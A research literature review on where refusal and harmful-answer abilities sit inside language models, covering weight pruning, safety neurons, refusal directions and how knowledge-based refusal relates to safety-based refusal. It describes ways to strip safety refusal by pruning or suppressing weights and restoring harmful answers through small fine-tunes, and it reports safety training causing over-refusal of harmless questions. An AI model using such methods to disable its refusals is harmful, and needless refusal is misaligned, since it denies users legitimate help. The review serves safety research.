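Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama 2 chat models that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights fit this description. Removing them raised the rate of successful attacks from zero to over 90% and only mildly affected other abilities. An attack counted as successful if the response contained none of the usual phrases of refusal, so the 90% figure measures how often the models failed to refuse, not how useful their harmful answers were. Keeping the same weights fixed during fine-tuning did little to protect refusal, which suggests that fine-tuning can bypass them by changing other weights.

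Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, changed activations instead of weights. They copied the activations of 20,000 feed-forward neurons, 3–6% of the total, from a safety-trained model into an earlier version of the same model while it ran. This recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety performance, while copying the activations of random neurons had no effect. Many of the safety neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but with different activations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, report that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters and are mostly in attention layers, which Chen and colleagues had not examined.

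These studies all find that a small part of a model has a large effect on safety, but they differ on which part. Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) warns that zeroing a neuron can put the residual stream into a state unlike any the model normally produces, causing effects unrelated to safety. It therefore replaces a neuron's activation with an average value and compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons.

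### Scoring weights one at a time

All three of the earlier studies looked for the parts of a model that make it safe. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that let a model produce a harmful answer once nothing stops it. They gathered harmful requests with full answers and calculated the loss on each answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The score of a weight W is

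I = W × ∂L/∂W

where ∂L/∂W, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss L changes as the weight increases. Take a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.04, which scores −0.02. Zeroing it lowers the weight by 0.5, so the loss rises by about 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, and the harmful answer becomes about 2% less likely. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce the answer. This is an estimate from the slope at the current weights, and it says little about what happens when many weights disappear together, so the researchers had to prune the weights and test the model.

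They averaged the scores over 412 requests and selected the weights that helped most. They then scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and protected every weight that scored high. They zeroed only the unprotected harmful-answer weights, which made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Eswar and colleagues' smallest edit zeroed 0.5% of a model's rows, at least 500 times as large a share.

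For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chosen settings marked roughly 300,000 weights as most helpful for harmful answers and put about 5 million on the protected list. Unless this model lies far outside the reported range, most of the 300,000 were also on that list and so were not pruned. Much of what a model uses to write a harmful answer is thus also what it uses to write anything else, and the method leaves those weights alone. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they make up the whole mechanism.

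### What the pruned models lost

Orgad and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 for willingness to answer, specificity and relevance, so a vague reply scores low even if it isn't a refusal. They tested the model on requests from a different dataset than the one they used to choose the weights.

In the hardest test, which combined disabled refusal with a further attack, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights ended at 0.13 and the one with 32 billion at 0.46, while both score about 0.66 when only their refusal is disabled. Against attacks that work through the prompt alone, pruning cut harmfulness by 44% to more than 99%. Pruning therefore badly damages the models' ability to produce harmful answers, but in two of the three models much of that ability survives the hardest test.

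A pruned model usually goes back to refusing if refusal still works, and otherwise often writes incoherent text, such as the same letter over and over. Its ability to give a harmful answer therefore stays impaired even when it can't refuse, which answers the worry that the impairment comes from competition with refusal.

Two controls tested whether the choice of weights mattered. In one, the researchers pruned random weights that matched the original set in number and size within every weight matrix. Neither harmfulness nor exam scores changed, which suggests that the original results were not an artefact of general damage from zeroing tens of thousands of weights. In the other, they spared the top-scoring weights and pruned the next group in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less, and the gap was widest in the hardest test.

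Pruning lowered scores modestly on most tests. On TriviaQA, which has the model answer trivia questions from memory, accuracy fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for the 14-billion-weight Qwen. The average on six reasoning and reading tests fell by 4 to 5 points. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too much. However, Orgad and colleagues also used TriviaQA accuracy to choose how many weights to prune, so the TriviaQA result is not an independent check.

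Harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests, revealed changes that the general exams would not have revealed. Llama refused 2% of these questions before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one now began 73% of its replies with an apology and the larger one 46%.

### The same weights for different kinds of harm

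If the pruned weights stored dangerous facts, pruning weights chosen with malware requests should affect responses about malware and little else. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning weights chosen with requests from one category of harm and measuring the effect on another. They first removed any request that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data.

Pruning weights for almost any one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. For example, pruning weights chosen with malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which require quite different knowledge. This effect across categories, together with the small number of weights involved, is good evidence that most of these weights do not store the facts used in harmful answers. They seem to affect whether the model can turn what it knows into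 a harmful answer.

The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped substantially with each other, but had almost no overlap with the weights chosen for trivia questions. The lack of overlap with trivia is less informative than it looks, because the method had already excluded the weights that ordinary instructions use most, which are the ones harmful answers and trivia would be most likely to share.

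The researchers also used the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. They chose weights using answers from a fine-tuned model, pruned those weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned model. The pruned models learned to give bad medical or financial advice as thoroughly as unpruned ones, but were less likely to misbehave on other topics. Pruning the harmful-answer weights had a much smaller and less consistent effect, so emergent misalignment and harmful answering appear to be mostly distinct problems.

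### Separation grows with safety training

Orgad and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. For each model, they tried many pruning settings and recorded the largest fall in harmfulness among the settings that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most 5 points. They tested all the models with an attack designed to get past refusal. For the chat models, they also repeated the test with refusal disabled.

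| Model | Fall in harmfulness | Fall with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 47.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after post-training | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 93.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after post-training | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral-7B, after instruction training only | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretrained | 37.1% | – |
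| Olmo 3 7B, after imitating example dialogues | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after learning from preferences | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

These figures look better than those from the held-out requests because the researchers used these requests for tuning and picked the best setting for each model. They are still useful for comparing models. For Llama, the reduction was nearly twice as large after post-training, for the same loss in trivia performance.

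The right-hand column shows two effects. In the Olmo model fine-tuned only to imitate dialogues, most of the reduction disappeared once refusal was disabled, so pruning had mainly made the model refuse more. From the preference-training stage on, most of the reduction remained. In Mistral, whose instruction training included no explicit safety training, pruning produced almost no reduction once refusal was disabled.

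The Qwen results are harder to interpret because the pretrained 14-billion-weight version was already at 93.5%. Orgad and colleagues report that it also refused or expressed caution in 48% of its responses before any pruning, and they suspect that its pretraining text included examples of refusal. This explanation is plausible, but it also suits their argument. Separation improved with model size. Among Qwen chat models, they could not separate the two abilities at 1.5 billion weights, could do so only with a significant trade-off at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

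To show that safety training causes the separation, researchers would need to train two copies of a model identically except for the safety examples. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't run that experiment. If they are right about the cause, safety training would not only add refusal but also concentrate part of the ability to produce harmful answers in weights that other abilities need less.

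### Producing, refusing and recognizing harm

To test for a double dissociation, the researchers also pruned models to remove refusal, using two methods, one of which removed far more weights than the other. They measured whether each pruned model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain why a request was harmful. The ranges in the table cover both methods.

| Model and target of pruning | Harmfulness score | Refusal rate | Harmful requests recognized | Harmless requests called harmful | Quality of explanations (1–5) | TriviaQA |
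|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unpruned | 0.55 | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 | 68% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 0.04 | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 | 64% |
| Llama, refusal | 0.73–0.78 | 6–11% | 99% | 39–63% | 3.0–3.8 | 63–67% |
| Qwen 14B, unpruned | 0.17 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 | 69% |
| Qwen 14B, harmful answers | 0.00 | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 | 65% |
| Qwen 14B, refusal | 0.64–0.78 | 4–19% | 18–63% | 0–12% | 2.4–3.7 | 64–69% |

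Pruning the weights linked to harmful answers nearly eliminated those answers and left refusal intact or stronger. When the weights linked to refusal were pruned instead, refusal nearly disappeared, but the model was still well able to give harmful answers. The earlier test with refusal disabled shows that this double dissociation is more than a side effect of competition between refusing and answering.

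The TriviaQA column is the most relevant to whether refusal can be separated from knowledge. The gentler method of pruning refusal kept accuracy within a point of the original in both models. The more drastic method, which removed about 2,600 times as many weights, lowered accuracy by 5 points. So a large change in refusal need not greatly reduce general factual recall, at least by this measure. But neither figure shows whether the models retained knowledge of the refused topics equally well.

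Pruning the weights tied to harmful answers damaged the models' ability to recognize and explain harm but left most of it intact. Llama still recognized every harmful request but began to misclassify a third of the harmless ones as harmful. It refused every request for an explanation, and Qwen refused 99%, but Llama's explanations were still good when the researchers bypassed its refusals. A test that did not bypass refusals would have scored both models near zero at explaining harm, even though they retained most of that ability.

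Removing refusal did more damage to judgments about harm. After the more drastic pruning, Qwen still wrote fluent explanations, but they made little sense. When asked why a request about pirating software was harmful, it replied that the phrase might refer to games about pirates. With the gentler method, explanation scores fell partly because models tended to carry out the request instead of explaining what was wrong with it, so a low score doesn't always mean lost understanding.

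The sets of weights for these abilities hardly overlapped, with any two sharing less than 3.3% of their combined weights. In Llama, even the two methods of removing refusal picked almost entirely different sets. As in Eswar and colleagues' experiments, quite different edits can produce the same change in refusal. A short run of neighbouring layers was enough to control refusal, while no run shorter than half the model accounted for harmful answers. Pruning Llama's ability to recognize harm also broke its trivia answers and fluency, so not every ability was separable.

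### Did the knowledge remain?

A pruned model that can explain why a request is dangerous evidently retains some knowledge of the subject. But stating that a poison is lethal takes far less knowledge than giving usable instructions, so the explanations can't show that all the details survived pruning.

Orgad and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with answers, and the models' harmful answers largely returned. Thirty examples can't teach a model the contents of five categories of harm, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the pruned models. Unlearning research describes such knowledge as suppressed.

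The recovery was only partial. The researchers had another language model rate how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Unpruned models had a median score of 9 after the same fine-tuning. The pruned models scored lower, and more of their answers fell between 1 and 4. Many of these low-scoring answers had the form of a harmful answer but little content. For example, when asked for a tool to write fake reviews, the unpruned Llama produced a detailed specification, while the pruned one named the tool and described it in a sentence.

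It may be that the missing details are still stored and fine-tuning on 30 examples didn't fully restore the model's access to them, or that pruning destroyed some of them. Orgad and colleagues favour the first explanation. Fine-tuning alone can't show which is correct, but a ranking test such as K might.

Fine-tuning on harmless data provides cleaner evidence, because the models couldn't learn harmful answers from the ordinary instructions and answers used in training. Across two tests on the same requests, the pruned 32-billion-weight Qwen's harmfulness score rose from about 0.01 to 0.15, while the unpruned version's rose from about 0.10 to 0.22. The pruned model therefore gained as much as the unpruned one. Similarly, in Kodama and colleagues' small networks, an erased clause came back after training on the others. In Llama, however, harmless fine-tuning restored very little, with the pruned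 model reaching only 0.04 against 0.30 for the unpruned one.

### Is there a safety subspace?

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Several proposed defences assume that safety occupies its own subspace, a limited set of directions in a model's weights, which a developer could protect during fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

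They subtracted a model's weights before alignment from its weights after alignment, and took the directions with the largest difference as candidates for a safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should matter much more for harmful training than for maths.

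The directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, the candidate directions, were effective for learning in general, both for maths and for harmful answers. In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, full fine-tuning on maths raised accuracy from 47% to 61%. Fine-tuning restricted to a quarter of the directions raised it to 53% with the candidates and 50% with random ones. On harmful answers, full fine-tuning raised a harmfulness score, which runs from 1 to 5, from 1.55 to 2.09. Restricted fine-tuning raised it to 1.80 with the candidates and about 1.65 with random directions.

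When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the candidate directions from the resulting weight change, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. They also compared the main directions of different weight changes. If alignment and harmful training act on a common safety mechanism, their weight changes should overlap the most, but that pair never had the largest overlap.

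The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the directions of largest change without first removing those that other abilities use, whereas Orgad and colleagues removed everything that ordinary tasks need and examined the rest. Two behaviours can depend on mostly the same parts of a model and still differ enough for an edit to change only one of them, as with the overlapping inputs in the two-neuron example.

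Even a small set of weights can span a large subspace. If an edit zeroes 100 weights that all lie in different rows and columns of a matrix, the change has rank 100, because each weight adds a direction. Llama has seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers, so 40,000 to 80,000 pruned weights average about 180 to 360 per matrix. These could span hundreds of directions in each matrix, which a search for a few dominant directions would miss.

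Model size may explain some of the remaining difference, since Orgad and colleagues also failed to find separation in a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a particular model, but they reject the idea of a stable subspace that holds only safety and persists through further training. The pruning results don't support that idea either, given the 70% refusal rate on financial questions and the return of harmful answers after fine-tuning. The work of Orgad and colleagues is encouraging for someone who wants to change refusal in one fixed model, but Ponkshe and colleagues' findings are more relevant to a developer who wants safety to last.

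### Pruning facts instead

Orgad and colleagues also tried to prune factual recall in the same way, because a method that can separate any ability from any other would reveal nothing special about harmful answers. In three models, they scored each weight by how much it helped answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They then zeroed the top-scoring weights, except those needed to follow ordinary instructions, and tried this at many settings.

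When pruning targeted trivia, no setting lowered trivia accuracy without also reducing the ability to produce harmful answers. The two fell roughly in proportion in all three models, so this method did not isolate factual recall. Pruning for harmful answers, by contrast, had cut them sharply with little loss of trivia accuracy.

The result should seriously concern anyone who hopes to delete knowledge by pruning, but it has several possible interpretations. Orgad and colleagues suggest that factual recall relies on general-purpose language mechanisms, so damaging it also harms other abilities. But harmful answers also need facts. The study's scorer rewards specific and relevant information, so a model that had lost its facts would score lower even if the edit changed nothing else. Together, the two experiments show only a single dissociation, as one would expect if a harmful answer requires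 factual recall and something more.

The list of protected weights may also have made the task harder. Some of the ordinary instructions ask for facts, so the method may have shielded the weights it was meant to find. Trivia covers many subjects, from geography to pop music, while an attempt to delete hazardous knowledge would target only one.

The biggest gap in this experiment is that Orgad and colleagues measured only one other ability, producing harmful answers. They didn't test whether the models could still reason, answer questions about a passage, or refuse. Pruning refusal can spare trivia, which is evidence for one half of a double dissociation between refusal and factual recall. The other half, losing facts while refusal stays the same, remains untested here.

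### Facts in rarely used directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) made some of the missing measurements for a different edit. They tried to stop a model from reciting memorized text, then measured the effect on its other abilities. They proposed that a memorized passage relies on directions in the weights that hardly any other text uses, while general skills rely on directions that many texts share.

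They measured this by curvature, which is how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. The loss on a single memorized passage can be very sensitive to some direction, but each passage has its own. Averaged over a large body of text, those directions look almost flat, while directions that many passages share stay curved.

For each weight matrix W, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and collected two sets of statistics. One set describes the activations entering the matrix, and the other describes the gradients at its output. Each gives a list of directions with eigenvalues that measure how heavily the text uses them. Pairing output direction i with input direction j gives a component of W, whose estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues:

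curvature of component (i, j) = λᵢ × μⱼ

The edit keeps the highest-curvature components needed to reach a set share of the total curvature and deletes the rest. Suppose the output eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the input eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, the products of these eigenvalues, totaling 50. To keep at least 60% of the total, the edit needs only the first component, which accounts for 72%, so it deletes the other three. This edit removes rarely used directions, whereas AlphaEdit writes new facts into them.

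Merullo and colleagues applied the edit at the 60% level to two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of memorized passages word for word, down from 99.9%. For famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, the rate fell to 16.1%. Other abilities declined by very different amounts.

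| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

For the two rows on factual questions, the researchers asked the model TriviaQA questions with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. The model did nearly as well as before when it had the page, so the edit can't have done much harm to its reading, phrasing or willingness to answer. It mostly lost recall. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because the model kept its performance on hard logic problems but got worse at two-digit sums.

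The edit separated factual recall from some abilities, including reading and logic, but not from arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues aren't sure why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorized sums, or arithmetic may need precise mechanisms that little other text uses.

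Accuracy on facts hardly changed for common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% for the rarest, a company and its chief executive. As in the two-neuron example, a test of famous facts could miss most of the damage. The difference also suggests that "factual knowledge" is too broad a target, because common facts seem to share more directions with general skills than obscure facts do. Hazardous technical details are probably more like the obscure facts, so they would be easier to remove than the trivia control implies, but this kind of edit would also remove other obscure facts.

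Merullo and colleagues did not measure refusal, so their edit doesn't show whether refusal would survive the loss of those facts. They also don't claim to have permanently removed the memorized text, and they expect some of it to resurface after further training.

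## Refusing by policy and refusing from ignorance: evidence from internal activity

In the two-neuron example, an edit that weakened "Sorry" on a harmful request also made the model guess a capital it hadn't stored. The same could happen in real models if safety refusals and ignorance refusals depend on the same mechanism. An edit that stops a model from refusing harmless medical questions could then also lead it to make up medical facts, and an edit that strengthens safety refusal could make it answer "I don't know" to questions whose answers it has stored.

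### How far the two refusals overlap

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares the two kinds of refusal directly, using sets of four prompts with nearly the same wording. For example, one prompt might ask how to find the phone number of something fictional, which a model should decline because there is nothing to know. Another might ask about a real but sensitive target, which a model should decline for privacy. The other two prompts are controls, with targets that the model can properly answer questions about. The researchers kept a set only if all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls, which left 213 of 269 sets. The six were three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, one from each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a copy of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

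For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the refused prompts and their controls. This gave one direction for ignorance refusal and one for safety refusal. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, so they overlap substantially. The extra training lowered this similarity slightly in all three families.

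The researchers also split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a part that the two share and a part specific to one. The shared part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the specific part 0.32–0.39. The first figure sounds like stronger agreement than the cosine, but both follow from it. For a cosine of c,

shared part = √((1 + c) / 2)  specific part = √((1 − c) / 2)

By this formula, even two unrelated directions would each have a shared part of 0.71.

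The cosine, c, also gives a rough idea of how much an edit to one direction would leak into the other. Erasing the safety direction at that layer would leave the ignorance direction with √(1 − c²) of its length, or 61–72%. A more careful edit could erase one and preserve the other exactly, but by Samanta and colleagues' bound it would have to amplify some input by a factor of at least 1.4 to 1.6, which is modest. The overlap therefore makes leaks likely but not inevitable.

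A probe trained to tell refused safety prompts from their controls also classified 80–86% of ignorance prompts correctly, where chance is 50%. Probes trained on ignorance prompts classified only 58–63% of safety prompts correctly. The researchers conclude that safety refusal relies more heavily on the shared part. A simpler explanation may be that the probes trained on ignorance prompts learned to detect invented names, which would not help them with safety prompts. That could also explain why they classified 95–96% of ignorance prompts correctly.

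The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last few layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently", on the ignorance side, from "illegal" and "privacy", on the policy side. The researchers infer that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

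To test this in the models' behaviour, the researchers added each direction to the residual stream while the models answered control prompts. Refusals generally increased, by a lot in the extra-trained Llama, moderately in Qwen and slightly in Gemma. In one example shown in the paper, adding only the specific part changed the reason the model gave for refusing. The researchers caution that the specific part need not be a separate mechanism.

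Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added a third reason for not answering, ambiguity in the question. For example, a user might ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out without saying which version. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the direction for any one reason also affected how often the model declined for the other two, while random directions had no effect. The shared part may therefore be a general tendency to withhold an answer that is not specific to harm.

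### Safety training that spreads to trivia

The six-model comparison also included several kinds of fine-tuning. One was safety training, which taught models to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that sound alarming. Another taught them to decline questions they couldn't answer. The table shows how each affected answers on TriviaQA.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
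|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 63% | 20% | 17% | 76% |
| Llama | Safety | 49% | 19% | 32% | 72% |
| Llama | Ignorance | 52% | 9% | 40% | 86% |
| Qwen | None | 45% | 30% | 25% | 60% |
| Qwen | Safety | 39% | 21% | 40% | 66% |
| Qwen | Ignorance | 44% | 11% | 45% | 80% |
| Gemma | None | 68% | 20% | 12% | 78% |
| Gemma | Safety | 45% | 13% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma | Ignorance | 53% | 9% | 37% | 85% |

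Safety training made all three models decline many more trivia questions, even though these are harmless. If the extra refusals had fallen mostly on questions the models would have got wrong, accuracy on the questions they still answered should have risen. It rose by 6 points in Qwen, stayed level in Gemma and fell in Llama. Ignorance training produced roughly as many refusals, but they fell much more often on questions the models would have got wrong.

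Some of the missing right answers may reflect damage to the models, since safety training also lowered MMLU scores, from 63% to 57% in Llama and from 71% to 57% in Gemma. The training fine-tuned every weight, and a narrower edit might have fewer side effects. The order of training also mattered. A Llama model given ignorance training and then safety training got 57% of the trivia questions right and declined 30%. With the order reversed, it got 42% right and declined half.

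### Declining the right questions

An edit can therefore change how often a model refuses, how well it chooses which questions to refuse, or both. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Refusal Index in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* to measure how well a model chooses. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

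Measuring those probabilities directly would require asking every question many times. Pan and colleagues instead ask each question once and allow the model to decline, then ask the declined questions again and require an answer. Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 50 wrong. When it has to answer the 50 it declined, it gets 35 wrong.

| | Wrong when it answers | Right when it answers |
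|---|---|---|
| Declined at first | 35 | 15 |
| Answered at first | 15 | 35 |

Pan and colleagues assume that the two underlying tendencies, to refuse and to err, follow a joint bell-shaped distribution once suitably rescaled. They find the correlation ρ that best fits the four counts and convert it to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

In this example ρ is 0.59 and the index is 0.57. If all four counts were 25, the index would be 0.

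Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. Prompts meant to make models more or less cautious changed the refusal rate a great deal but usually changed the index little. Telling a model to be careful mostly made it decline more often, without making it better at choosing which questions to decline. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index between models, and size wasn't a strong predictor either. The model's developer mattered more. For example, both Claude models did better than expected from their accuracy, while the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models did worse.

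The index would be a useful check on a safety edit. If the edit only shifts the model's threshold for declining, as the prompts seem to have done, the index should stay about the same. A fall would mean that refusals had become less closely tied to what the model doesn't know. The studies of refusal edits in the earlier sections didn't measure this. The test would have to use harmless questions, because a model can often answer the harmful questions it rightly refuses, and the index counts those refusals as mistakes.

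### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how a model detects that it lacks knowledge. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, to look for directions that were active for only one of the two groups.

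Some of these directions worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for unfamiliar names, including "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening it made the smaller Gemma chat model decline nearly every question about unknown names and, in one example, a question about a famous basketball player. A weight edit that disabled the direction greatly reduced ignorance refusals. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama.

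Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the pretrained Gemma models, before any chat training, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

The same signal also affects recall. When a model answers a question about a person, attention heads in later layers copy facts from the name to the last position, where the answer forms. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for familiar names. An edit to this signal could therefore change whether the model answers or declines, and could also keep a fact from reaching the output even though the weights still store it.

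Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features (directions with an identifiable meaning) that represent "can't answer" appears to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the model was asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays, these features stayed active and the model apologized. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

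This account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to amplify features far beyond their natural strength to get an effect.

Recognizing a name also doesn't mean knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline instead.

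If other models work this way, the effect of deleting facts about a person may depend on whether the edited model still recognizes the name. If it does, it may invent an answer. Otherwise it may reply "I don't know" even if the edit left the facts in place, so that reply is weak evidence that an unlearning edit removed the knowledge.

### What triggers a safety refusal

Safety refusals, by contrast, are off by default, and something about the request has to trigger them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Transformer Circuits Thread study found features for particular dangers that feed into features for harmful requests in general, which activate refusal. Some of these refusals need factual knowledge. The model declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but it would write one for either product alone. An edit that deleted this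 fact might also delete the refusal. The pruning studies left open whether a model can lose facts and keep refusing, and for requests like this one it may not be able to.

Recognizing harm and refusing are still distinct steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of three chat models at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request and the last token before the model's reply. They focused on the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activity for accepted harmful requests resembled that for other harmful requests, and the activity for refused harmless requests resembled that for other harmless ones. Just before the reply, the activity grouped requests by whether the model was about to accept or refuse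 them.

Similarity alone doesn't show that a model uses either signal, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is also a word of refusal. The harmfulness direction thus changed the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly affected its choice of words.

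In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also report that refusal and recognition of harm become nearly independent in the deeper layers of three models.

Zhao and colleagues built a simple detector from the harmfulness signal, and it correctly classified 79–100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. The models already had most of the information they needed to answer, so a developer trying to reduce these refusals wouldn't have to teach them which requests are safe.

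### How much of its moral knowledge a refusal uses

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked whether refusal depends on a model's broad sense of right and wrong or only on a narrow signal of harm. The main experiment used Olmo 3 and 42 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Copying internal activity from one request in a pair to the other changed the model's signals for refusal and for moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the activity along directions for moral content, using from one to 16 directions. The table shows how much of the full effect remained.

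| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions kept changing the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than copying all 16 moral directions did. Refusal in Olmo 3 seems to use little of the moral content the model represents. This evidence is only suggestive, because the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero.

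Suppressing refusal in Olmo 3 cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero. A probe could still identify moral content perfectly, and the model scored 73% on moral judgment with refusal intact and 75% with it suppressed. The model's moral understanding evidently didn't depend on its ability to refuse.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so refusal seems to draw on moral content broadly. Suppressing refusal lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while suppressing random directions left it at about 75%. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal responded to more than the single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, resembled Olmo 3, but the evidence for this is only correlational.

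Safety refusal also seems to form later in training than ignorance refusal. In Olmo 3, the moral directions had formed by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees. But the final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. The ignorance signals identified by Ferrando and colleagues date from pretraining.

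These findings are compatible with the large overlap between the two kinds of refusal. Harm and unfamiliarity may be separate signals, with separate origins, that lead to the same tendency to decline. If so, an edit to the harm signal should have little effect on "I don't know" answers, while an edit to the shared tendency should change both kinds of refusal. None of these studies tested that prediction.

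### Do separate directions mean separate knowledge?

Even if refusal and knowledge have separate directions, an edit that changes one may still affect the other. Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions for refusal and moral judgment were nearly at right angles in both models, with a cosine of 0.10 in Olmo 3 and 0.08 in Llama. Yet suppressing refusal hardly affected moral judgment in Olmo 3 and lowered it by 15 points in Llama, although judging by the angles alone, one would expect Llama to be at least as safe to edit.

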